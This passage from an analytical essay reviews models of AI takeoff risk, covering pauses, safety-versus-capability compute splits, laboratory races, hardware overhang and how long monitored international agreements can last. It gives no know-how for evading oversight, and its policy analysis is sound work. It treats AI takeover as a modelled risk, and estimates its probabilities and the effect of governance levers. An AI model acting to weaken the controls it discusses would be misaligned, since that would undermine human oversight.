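The same slowdown lowers the risk by 20 percentage points under the rule in the first row and raises it by 4 under the rule in the second. In the second row, the slowdown leaves the step risk unchanged but adds state risk because exposure lasts longer. Without state risk, the second row would show 75 percent in both columns, and only the split would matter. Nobody has measured which rule is closer to the truth.

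Gan tests a version in which safety learning from dedicated compute grows with the amount of that compute as well as its share. Delay is more valuable in this version. A 12-month pause that moves the research compute to safety leaves a 7 percent risk, compared with 20 percent in the baseline. The rule that slows down only at the ceiling leaves about 1 percent, compared with 64.5 percent in the baseline.

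These results are consistent with the second row of the table because the two cases involve different kinds of delay. With a quarter of the chips, capability and safety research slow down together. In Gan's pause, capability research stops while safety research continues with a growing stock of chips. By month 30, the laboratory has 32 times the compute it started with, so the compute-dependent part of a month's safety work produces more than five times as much knowledge as it did at the start, for the same share of compute. Such a pause changes the split as well as the pace, so it can be very useful even if slowing both kinds of research in proportion would do harm.

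The baseline also assumes that what researchers learn from early models remains fully useful for later ones. This matters especially for learning first, because that policy does so much of its learning before the most dangerous systems exist. If half of the knowledge became obsolete over the takeoff, keeping both promises under learning first would require safety research to be 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value, instead of 0.69 times. A regulator relying on Gan's own estimate could then no longer promise both.

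The test for one more month assumes that development after the pause follows its old path. But a laboratory that resumed giving half of its compute to capability research would use its extra chips to make up some of the lost time. After a year's pause at the start, it would finish takeoff only 5.2 months late. In Gan's model, this would lower the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research produced nothing, because the laboratory would pass more quickly through the later levels, where state risk is high. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, and the faster progress removes 0.201. This benefit depends on step risk being exactly proportional to pace. If rapid steps were more dangerous than slow ones, catching up could make the pause harmful.

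### Lower risk and a longer takeoff

Many people think a catastrophe is much less likely than 75 percent. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. He repeats the analysis for full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and finds that the productivity needed to keep both promises stays the same.

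This is less reassuring than it sounds, because he assumes that the year's pause removes the same fraction of the hazard in every case and lowers the ceiling to match. The ratio between the final hazard and the ceiling is then always the same. The benefit of the pause in percentage points does change:

| Risk at full speed | Risk after the 12-month pause | Matching ceiling per month |
|---|---|---|
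| 75% | 40% | 0.0492 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.0102 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 0.0037 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 0.0018 |

A year's delay lowers the estimated risk by about 3 percentage points for someone who starts at 5 percent, and by 35 points for someone who starts at 75 percent. The first person could reasonably accept the whole model and still think the delay isn't worth it.

Gan also tries a takeoff that lasts 36 months at full speed, with the same 75 percent risk and the same effect of a year's pause. The required productivity falls a little, to 0.50 times the fitted value for any policy and 0.59 for learning first. At that lower productivity, learning first leaves a 7 percent risk. But customers go without services until month 48, so they lose 43 percent of their five-year value instead of 13 percent.

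## How much can a larger safety share do if the pace stays the same?

A laboratory can give safety research more compute without slowing capability research if it takes that compute from what it uses to serve customers. How much this would help depends partly on how much compute safety research already gets, and the few public figures are hard to compare.

### Pledges, reports and measurements

OpenAI made its 2023 pledge of 20 percent when it announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received this compute and got far less, from an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

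Quartz reports that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One person it quotes complained that OpenAI never made clear whether the pledge meant 20 percent a year for four years or 5 percent a year. In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI dissolved the team and folded it into its broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. That figure leaves out any other safety work at the company.

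Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues have asked for much more. Their paper *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), which Gan cites, calls for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

| Figure | Safety's share | Share of what | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, spread over four years | Pledge |
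| OpenAI's Superalignment team | 1–2% | OpenAI's compute | Press report |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least 33% | Research and development budgets | Recommendation |
| Anthropic, one week of 2026 | About 6% | Research compute | Company's rough estimate |
| Gan's scenario | 5% | All compute | Assumption |

Gan's 5 percent for safety is a share of total compute, while Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent is a share of research compute. In Gan's scenario, capability and safety research together take 55 percent of total compute, so his 5 percent is about 9 percent of research compute, or 1.5 times Anthropic's estimate. A third of research compute in his scenario would be about 18 percent of the total. If research takes roughly two thirds of Anthropic's compute, its 6 percent is probably about 4 percent of its total.

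Laboratories disclose more about how they divide compute between research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's filing that at least 66 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research and development and for running models. Neither source separates safety research from capability research. Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to a passage of the filing that Gan quotes, so even the company may not have a reliable figure for that split.

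### What a larger share buys

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan uses the scenario from his work on pauses to work out what would happen if a regulator made a laboratory devote more of its compute to safety. Safety learning in that scenario has strongly diminishing returns to compute, so raising safety's share from 5 to 25 percent makes learning only 0.5 + 0.5 × √5, or about 1.6, times as fast.

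Gan uses an index of services to measure what customers lose. Their benefit rises with the square root of the compute they get, since they put the first units to the most valuable uses. If their share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, they lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the benefit they would have had during takeoff. The regulator accepts losses up to a limit, which Gan calls the service budget. His main results use a budget of 11.5 percent, which equals about two months of average services during takeoff.

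The table shows the risk if safety keeps a larger share of compute throughout takeoff, all the extra compute comes from the share that serves customers, and capability research keeps its 50 percent. The rows for 10 and 25 percent are calculated from Gan's formulas, and the risks in the other rows are the ones he reports.

| Safety's share | Customers' share | Speed of safety learning | Benefit customers lose during takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
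|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 1.0 | none | 75% |
| 10% | 40% | 1.2 | 6% | 65% |
| 14.8% | 35.2% | 1.4 | 11.5% | 58% |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6 | 25% | 46% |
| 45.7% | 4.3% | 2.0 | 69% | 31% |

Giving safety the first 5 extra percentage points of compute lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. Raising safety's share from 25 to 45.7 percent takes about four times as much extra compute and lowers the risk by another 15 points. Even when customers give up nearly all their compute, the risk at full speed is still 31 percent.

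In the same scenario, a year's pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk to 40 percent, with safety still getting 5 percent of compute. Without a pause, safety would need about 31 percent of compute throughout takeoff to lower the risk almost as much, which would leave 19 percent for customers. The model's setup favours the pause in this comparison, because the 40 percent was an input.

### What supports the learning curve

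Gan chose the curve and did not estimate it from data. The 40 percent judgment can't be used to estimate it either, because the pause he fits to that judgment keeps safety at its starting share of 5 percent of compute. The judgment determines how much a month of safety research achieves at that share, and it would fit equally well if extra compute achieved far more than the curve assumes or almost nothing.

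This leaves a wide range of possible results. The next table keeps Gan's value for learning at the starting share and varies only how much of that learning needs compute. Safety's share is 25 percent in every row, and the compute comes from customers.

| Part of safety learning that needs compute | Speed of safety learning | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2 | 25% |
| Half, as Gan assumes | 1.6 | 46% |
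| A tenth | 1.1 | 69% |

Quintupling the compute for safety research lowers the risk by 50 points if the research is limited by compute, but by only 6 points if it is limited by people's time and judgment.

There is some indirect evidence about how much more compute would help safety research. The Superalignment team repeatedly asked for chips, which suggests that its researchers expected more compute to help, but we can't tell from this how much it would have helped. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers tended to settle on the same approach, which is a reason to expect diminishing returns.

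A better test would be to run the same safety projects with one, two and five times the compute and ask independent assessors how much each version reduced the danger. The assessment is the hard part because, as Gan points out, safety knowledge in his model means a reduction in hazard, which publication counts and scores on evaluation tasks would not measure.

Gan also varies how productive safety research is without changing the shape of the curve. At the fitted productivity, a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, paid for by customers, lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. If safety research is half as productive, the same share lowers the risk from 94 to 88 percent. If it is a quarter as productive, the risk falls from 98 to 97 percent.

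Despite these differences, the regulator's best choice hardly changes. Gan looks for a constant split that does reasonably well whichever version of safety research is true. In the ten versions where safety research doesn't also advance capability, the split he selects is always within 0.3 percentage points of the best constant split he tested. A regulator could therefore be fairly confident about how to divide a given service budget but have little idea how much safety that split would produce.

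### Spending the safety compute early

For the same loss to customers, a larger safety share early on reduces risk more than a constant share does. If safety gets 25.8 percent of compute for about the first 12 months and then returns to 5 percent, customers still lose 11.5 percent of their benefit, but the risk falls to 52 percent instead of 58 percent.

The early months are a good time to raise the safety share. The laboratory has only an eighth of the compute that it will have at month 18, and its models are weaker, so customers lose fewer services for each point added to the share. At month 12, nearly 90 percent of the danger is still ahead, and the laboratory has about 0.66 more units of safety knowledge than it would have had at the starting share. That extra knowledge cuts the later hazard by almost half.

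Gan lowers the risk to 51 percent by letting safety's share of compute change at up to eleven points during takeoff. Safety starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share falls in steps back to 5 percent by halfway through the rise in capability, around month 15. Capability research keeps half of the compute throughout, and every capability arrives on its original date.

The same approach lowers the risk from 25 percent to 14 percent for someone who puts the full-speed risk at 25 percent, and from 5 percent to 2.6 percent for someone who puts it at 5 percent. The cumulative hazard falls by about 49 percent in both cases.

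All of these results assume that the danger ends when takeoff does. A temporary increase in safety research is of little use if the danger persists. If the final systems stay as dangerous to run as they were at the end of takeoff until further research makes them safer, a constant safety share of 14.5 percent leaves a risk of over 99 percent.

Putting more compute into safety early would also be a mistake if safety research became much more productive later, for example because better models could do more of it. Gan calculates that productivity would have to rise more than threefold during takeoff before safety's share of compute should grow relative to customers' share. A smaller rise could be enough if lessons from early systems are much less useful for later ones, or if safety research benefits from the growth in total compute.

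### Taking the compute from capability research

The extra compute for safety can also come from capability research, which slows the pace as well as changing the split. In Gan's scenario, each percentage point of compute moved from capability to safety research delays the end of takeoff by about three days and removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers. The slower pace gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, which outweighs the longer exposure to dangerous systems.

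The advantage disappears if safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as the fitted value. The extra exposure then matters more than the extra learning, and a point of compute taken from customers removes more hazard.

Slowing capability research also hurts customers, because better models reach them later and they may have to wait longer for more compute. Gan assumes that the laboratory no longer needs capability research once takeoff is over, which frees half of its compute. If customers can use all of it, their share jumps from 45 to 95 percent, and each day of delay postpones that jump. In that case, taking compute from customers during takeoff removes more hazard for each unit of benefit they lose than taking it from capability research. If customers can't use the freed compute, perhaps because the laboratory built it for training, a delay does them little harm, and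 it is better to take compute from capability research.

In Gan's baseline, the break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after takeoff. If customers can use less than that, taking compute for safety from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers. If they can use more, the reverse is true.

With the 11.5 percent service budget, the source of the safety compute makes very little difference to the risk. Under the best rules Gan found, the risk is 50.1 percent when cuts to capability research are allowed and 51.0 percent when all the compute must come from customers. This 0.9-point gap assumes that customers can't use the freed compute. If they can, the gap is 0.002 points. So in this scenario, a regulator with a modest budget could get almost all of the available reduction in risk without changing the pace. Gan searched numerically among a limited set of rules,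 so better ones may exist.

The gap widens when the regulator is willing to ask more of customers:

| Service budget | Only customers pay | Capability research may also pay, customers can use all freed compute | Capability research may also pay, customers can use none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

As customers' share of compute shrinks, each further point they lose matters more to them, while the loss from giving up a point of capability research does not grow in the same way. Once the budget exceeds about 30 percent, slowing capability research hurts customers less for the same reduction in hazard, even if they could later use all of the freed compute. The best rules then slow capability research mostly at the beginning of takeoff, because this delays every later capability while the systems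 in use are still fairly safe. An early pause is better than a late one for the same reason.

### Which source fits actual laboratories

Where the compute for extra safety research should come from also depends on the laboratory's initial split. Losing one percentage point of compute slows capability research less when its share is very large. Gan finds that the extra compute should come from capability research if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the total, whatever customers can use later, and from customers' share if capability research starts with less than 42 percent.

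Real laboratories may be above or below the upper limit. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research.

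The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The 73 percent includes free users, safety research and the company's own use of its models. Tom's Hardware's estimate of 66 percent leaves out free users but still includes internal use, so the true share for capability research could easily be below 64 percent.

The answer also depends on how quickly extra services lose value for customers. If customers' benefit grows with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the extra compute for safety should come from capability research, even when customers could use everything that research frees. If the benefit grows almost in proportion to compute, the extra compute should come from customer services whether or not customers could use everything. Gan cites short-run estimates of demand for language models which suggest that extra services lose value quickly. This would favour slowing capability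 research, though he notes that customers may respond more strongly to prices in the long run.

Laboratories sometimes slow capability work for safety reasons. According to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay can make the company's systems safer without raising the safety share of compute, so that share is an incomplete measure of a laboratory's safety effort.

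### Safety work that advances capability

The calculations so far treat safety and capability research as separate. If some safety research also makes systems more capable, giving it more compute will speed up progress even when capability research keeps the same share.

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the laboratory trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. This can stop a model from giving harmful answers, but it also makes the model more useful and easier to sell. Safety researchers have argued over whether working on the method did more good than harm.

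Paul Christiano defended research on training models with human feedback in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the method had mattered little to companies' profits so far, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He expected safety research in general to add only a small part of total capability progress, since few people do it and they are not trying to speed things up.

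Christiano also thought that avoiding the method would have a disadvantage, because people would underestimate what AI systems could do. Progress would be slower for a while but then more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Researchers use the term "capability overhang" for such a gap between what systems could do and what people have got them to do.

The main reply to Christiano, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, doubts that others would soon have made the same discoveries, because few people worked at the leading edge of machine learning and there was little commercial pressure to find such improvements before ChatGPT. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to reason step by step. A small group around the game AI Dungeon knew about the technique for years before it became widely known. Laboratories then began training models to do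 it.

The critics think this example also counts against closing overhangs on purpose, because finding out what a system can do is itself capability progress. They add that if every safety researcher dismissed their own contribution to capabilities as small, the contributions would add up. Capability work already brings more money and prestige, so the critics want overwhelming evidence before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of safety.

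The critics also argue that a small early gain grows over time and can bring dangerous AI much closer. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind objected that this doesn't follow from exponential growth. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that adds 10 percent brings every later level forward by the same amount, about seven weeks, even though the gain in capability keeps growing. Another commenter agreed, but thought a different pattern of growth might give the critics' result.

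In Gan's scenario, time gained early in takeoff shrinks by the end. If a discovery let the laboratory skip the first month of takeoff research, takeoff would end only about 11 days sooner, because by the end the laboratory has enough compute to do that month's work in 11 days. A discovery that made all capability research 10 percent faster throughout takeoff would save about a month. Whether human feedback did much harm therefore depends largely on whether it advanced the field once or permanently sped it up, for instance by attracting investment.

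### How spillovers change the results

Gan accounts for spillovers by assuming that a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. If safety's share grows from 5 to 14.5 percent using compute that would have served customers, the pace rises by about 2 percent and takeoff ends about six days earlier. The risk is 58.7 percent, compared with 58.1 percent without the spillover. To keep the pace unchanged, the regulator would have to cut capability research from 50 to 48.1 percent of compute.

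Even if safety compute advanced capability as much as capability research does, the pace would rise by only about 8 percent, while safety learning would be 35 percent faster. In this model, spillovers reduce the benefit of a larger safety share but do not come close to cancelling it.

Spillovers from safety research to capability have a bigger effect on how much compute the regulator can take from customers. Because takeoff ends sooner, customers get better models and the freed compute earlier, which partly offsets what they gave up. A regulator who knew about the spillover could take more compute from customers within the same service budget and lower the risk by about another 5 percentage points. For this reason, Gan finds that learning whether safety research advances capability would help a regulator more than learning whether that research is weak or strong.

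Gan's spillover is proportional to the compute that safety research uses. The effect of human feedback came instead from an idea that other laboratories could easily copy. One such idea might speed up the whole industry by far more than 2 percent, even if developing it took hardly any compute. An accurate record of a laboratory's safety share would not show this speedup, so anyone who wants to raise the share without changing the pace would also have to measure the pace.

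Capability research can also help safety, because better models can do more of the safety research. In Gan's variant where the productivity of safety research triples during takeoff, the constant 14.5 percent safety share lowers the risk from 78 to 62 percent, a slightly smaller fall than in the baseline. At the starting share, researchers learn as much in total as in the baseline, but more of it comes late, when much of the danger has already passed.

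## Do competition and growing hardware tie the pace to the split?

In the calculations so far, a single laboratory or regulator chooses both the pace of capability research and the split of compute. When several laboratories compete, each laboratory's best choice depends on what the others do, and they may end up with a pace and a split that none of them wanted. Growing hardware also connects the two, because the same share of compute for capability research produces faster progress with every new batch of chips.

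### A race between firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each want to be first to build AGI. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. In equilibrium, no firm can do better by changing its split while the others keep theirs.

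Firms have more reason to move fast when they have more rivals. A firm with no competitors can slow down and still get AGI later, but if it has nine competitors, it will probably lose the prize to one of them and still face the danger from whatever they build. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both total speed and the probability that AGI, once it arrives, is catastrophic.

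They also find that firms expect to gain from AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, firms expect to lose from AGI but race anyway. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer below the critical number of firms and more dangerous above it.

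A small game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The probability of catastrophe equals the share of resources the winning firm puts into speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to every firm. Firms discount the future by 5 percent a year. A firm working alone would take ten years on average to build AGI if it put all its resources into speed, and forty if it put in a quarter of them.

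| Firms | Each firm's expected gain when AGI arrives | Risk | Average wait | Risk with ten times the resources | Average wait with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.59 | 21% | 48 years | 12% | 8.6 years |
| 2 | +0.15 | 23% | 22 years | 21% | 2.4 years |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 13 years | 25% | 1.3 years |
| 5 | −0.13 | 27% | 7.3 years | 28% | 0.7 years |
| 10 | −0.23 | 30% | 3.3 years | 31% | 0.3 years |

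The effect of extra resources here depends on whether there are fewer or more than three firms. With fewer than three, each firm looks forward to AGI and gives up some safety to get it sooner. Extra resources bring AGI soon anyway, so the firms can be more careful. With more than three, each firm expects to lose from AGI and has reason to go slowly to postpone the loss. Extra resources weaken that reason for caution, because AGI arrives soon even if the firm holds back.

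Risk in this game depends only on the split. A limit on chips slows progress, but it also changes the risk because firms respond by choosing a different split. If two firms lose nine tenths of their resources, AGI arrives about 19 years later, but the risk from it rises from 21 to 23 percent.

### Leads, enmity and the price of compute

A 2016 race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman makes the split depend on how far the leader is ahead. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each firm in the model has a capability, the speed it could reach without any precautions, and gives up some of that speed for safety. Firms also differ in enmity, or how much they mind a rival winning. At an enmity of 0, a firm is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own, while at 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

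Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, which is also the probability that its AI is safe. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. If it values its own safe win at 1 and the leader's at 1 − e, where e is enmity, it will let the leader win as long as

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore adopt a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, and the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 60 percent. Doubling the lead alone lowers it to 20 percent, and doubling the enmity alone raises it to 80 percent.

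More competitors usually mean a smaller lead. If firms' capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the top firm leads by one third on average with two firms and by one sixth with five. If every firm becomes twice as capable, the lead doubles and the risk falls. More resources can therefore make this race safer too, but only if they widen the lead.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, shows that safety falls as compute gets cheaper if stronger systems need enough extra work to make them safe. It also finds that a large subsidy to a single developer can raise safety as high as the government likes, because that developer can stay ahead and still pay for precautions. Spending the same public money to lower the price of compute for everyone could reduce safety instead.

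Whether more rivals make a race more dangerous also depends on how a model represents the race, including where the danger comes from. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studies players who might all perish if their activity exceeds some unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. Polborn's two models differ on whether more competitors increase the danger.

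### What a month is worth to a racing laboratory

Gan adds competition to the earlier takeoff scenario. He compares what happens when three laboratories each choose their own research share with what happens when a common rule sets one share for all three. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. Under the common rule, the laboratories lose only the time value of money from a month of delay, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. Under the common rule that is best for them, they therefore keep slowing development until V falls to 0.0025.

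A laboratory deciding alone gets less from waiting. If it is one of N laboratories, its month of delay lowers the industry's hazard by only V/N. It pays the whole cost of its own delay, r, and it also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize. It accepts the delay only if

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Gan sets π, the prize's share of the industry's value at the end of takeoff, at one half. He sets κ, which measures how much a head start helps, at 0.075, so being a year ahead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. With three laboratories, V must be at least 0.083, 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

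| Who decides | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

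Gan chose κ to make three laboratories race at a 50 percent research share, so the model doesn't predict that pace. He also counts only what the laboratories own when takeoff ends. This leaves out the revenue and public benefits of having better models sooner, so it understates the losses from very long delays. If the common rule may delay takeoff by no more than a year, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the risk is 47 percent.

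The effect of adding laboratories also depends on Gan's assumption that their number doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, the laboratories may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases he calculates, up to five laboratories.

If someone puts the full-speed risk at 25 percent, the common rule lowers their estimate to 3.8 percent. If the full-speed risk were below about 12 percent, laboratories would put more than half of their compute into capability research even if speed didn't help them win, because the danger would be too small to outweigh their impatience.

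Competition also weakens policies that change only the split. In the previous section, a 25 percent safety share taken from customers' compute lowered the risk to 46 percent, provided capability research kept its 50 percent share. Gan finds that racing laboratories would instead raise capability research to 75 percent of compute, the most the rule allows, because more safety research lowers the hazard and each month of delay then removes less of it. The risk falls only to 54 percent, and customers get no compute until takeoff ends.

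Better safety research also leads racing laboratories to speed up. If each month of research produced 25 percent more safety knowledge, the full-speed risk would fall to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but only to 66 percent after the laboratories sped up. In the cases Gan tests with more productive research, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain in safety.

One laboratory's restraint achieves little. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments, finding, according to UChicago Harris, that rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly promises to be careful, and that this can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on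 the size of the prize, and at his baseline values rivals don't respond to a small amount of restraint.

If laboratories published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, which would also end Gan's race. Each laboratory's research would then advance the whole industry and raise the industry's hazard, so each would have the same reason to slow down as under the common rule. In practice, laboratories could withhold findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever the laboratories published.

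### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith argues that it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to.

He imagines that two countries, yours and a rival, could build superintelligence. If yours builds it first, there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the future. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent. If the rival is sure to rush, you have good reason to rush too. But if neither rushes, the eventual risk is only 10 percent, and the future lies somewhere between what the two countries want. Rushing would then add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which could easily outweigh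 the advantage of winning.

The answer depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. If a government values extinction at 0, a future shaped by its own country at 1 and a future shaped by the rival at v, rushing alone is worth 0.5 to it. If mutual restraint leads to a future halfway between the two countries' futures, restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, which is better than rushing alone if v is above about 0.11. A government that sees a rival's victory as hardly better than extinction is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma even with Carlsmith's numbers.

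Beliefs about the danger matter just as much. If a government thinks that rushing carries the same 10 percent risk as restraint, it will rush whenever it prefers its own victory to the shared outcome. Carlsmith accepts that such beliefs could make the situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger wouldn't want an agreement at all. But he argues that nobody should assume from the start that cooperation is impossible, because in a stag hunt that assumption can itself prevent cooperation. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also disputes the familiar argument that a country must build advanced AI because its rivals will.

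Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows how the same competitors might pause at one point and race at another. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, while the level of capability that people can handle safely rises at a fixed rate. If the firms are equally capable, they both pause when they are slightly above the safe level and both race when they are far above it. Racing remains an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can. Safety work that advances at a fixed rate therefore doesn't guarantee restraint, because firms also have to expect each other to wait for it.

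### Hardware that builds up during a slowdown

Factories keep making chips while capability research is paused, so laboratories advance faster once it resumes. Researchers call the accumulated compute a hardware overhang. Some critics of slowing down argue that much of the time gained early is lost later, when time is more useful because researchers have stronger systems to study and to help them.

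In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists a version of this argument among the objections she had heard. In that version, speeding up now might force slower progress later. Carlsmith, who supports preparing to restrain AI, also worries that progress that has built up could harm a society that has had no time to adapt.

Gan's formulas give a rough idea of the size of the problem. The table assumes a pause at the start of takeoff, after which capability research returns to its earlier 50 percent share. The third column covers the second half of the rise in capability, which is the more dangerous half.

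| Length of pause | Length of takeoff after the pause | Time spent in the second half | Overall delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 2.9 months | none |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 2.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 1.4 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 0.8 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause gives the laboratory twelve extra months at the beginning and costs it nearly seven later, but less than one of those seven is lost from the most dangerous half. The laboratory would finish takeoff with less safety knowledge only if it learned more than about seven and a half times as much from a month of research in that half as from an earlier month. For a three-year pause, the threshold is about eleven times. So if safety knowledge is what matters, the overhang usually reduces the benefit of a pause without reversing it.

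The argument is stronger for work that people can do only on the newest systems. After a three-year pause, the laboratory would pass through the most dangerous half of takeoff in 24 days instead of almost three months. If evaluators needed a month to test each new model, they could not finish one round of tests in that time, however much they had learned during the pause.

A regulator can avoid this burst of progress by keeping the research share low after the pause, as in Gan's learn-then-replay policy. After a three-year pause, 0.8 percent of compute would be enough to restore the original pace. But such a rule becomes harder to enforce as compute grows. After the pause, a laboratory could double the speed of its research by secretly moving another 2.3 percent of its compute into it, whereas at the start of takeoff even all its chips would not have been enough.

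Another reply is to slow the growth of hardware as well. Grace lists reducing the compute available for AI as one way to slow AI down, for instance by regulating chip production and trade. If the stock of chips stayed constant during the pause, takeoff would still last 18 months afterwards. Even without such rules, a slowdown might reduce investment, because laboratories would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for research. But if they used the chips to serve customers, the revenue could pay for more chips. Gan assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate, which leaves out both possibilities.

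### How long an agreement can last

Growing hardware also makes agreements between countries less stable. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a follower six months behind that agree to stop capability research for three years. The follower might secretly continue and overtake the leader. If it did so from the start of the pause, catching up would take 12 months, because it has been learning mostly from the leader's advances and has less to learn from them as it catches up. Catching up would take 8.6 months if the follower first complied for one year and 5.7 months if it complied for two, because it would have more chips to close the same capability gap.

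The leader therefore has less and less time to detect cheating and respond, and both countries must pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, inspections deter cheating if they have about a 32 percent chance of discovering it before the follower catches up. At first, this means they must be able to detect a secret programme at a rate of 0.032 a month. After two years the required rate is 0.067, but the benefits of cooperation justify paying for a rate of no more than 0.056, so the agreement can last until month 18.9.

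| Change to the example | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | never starts |

These dates depend on the values Gan chose for what each country gains by cooperating, cheating or racing. He also treats the follower passing the paused leader as decisive, although in his simulation the leader would still finish takeoff first after resuming research. He assumes a prisoner's dilemma, so each country wants to cheat if it thinks it can escape a response. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, a country that trusted the other to comply would want to comply too, and monitoring would mainly have to maintain that trust.

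A long mutual pause also doesn't guarantee safety. With safety research continuing, a two-year pause lowers the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from both countries' programmes. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the same pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 79 percent.

If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable to both countries, and the agreement can last longer, until month 25.5. This safety commitment helps keep capability progress slow, whereas a higher safety share sped it up among Gan's racing laboratories, because nothing limited the share that went to capability research. Where competition sets both the pace and the split, a policy aimed at one will usually change the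 other. A regulator that wants to change only the split therefore also has to limit capability research at every laboratory, and one that limits only the pace has to watch where the freed compute goes.

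## What do the models imply for proposals to slow, pause or speed up AI?

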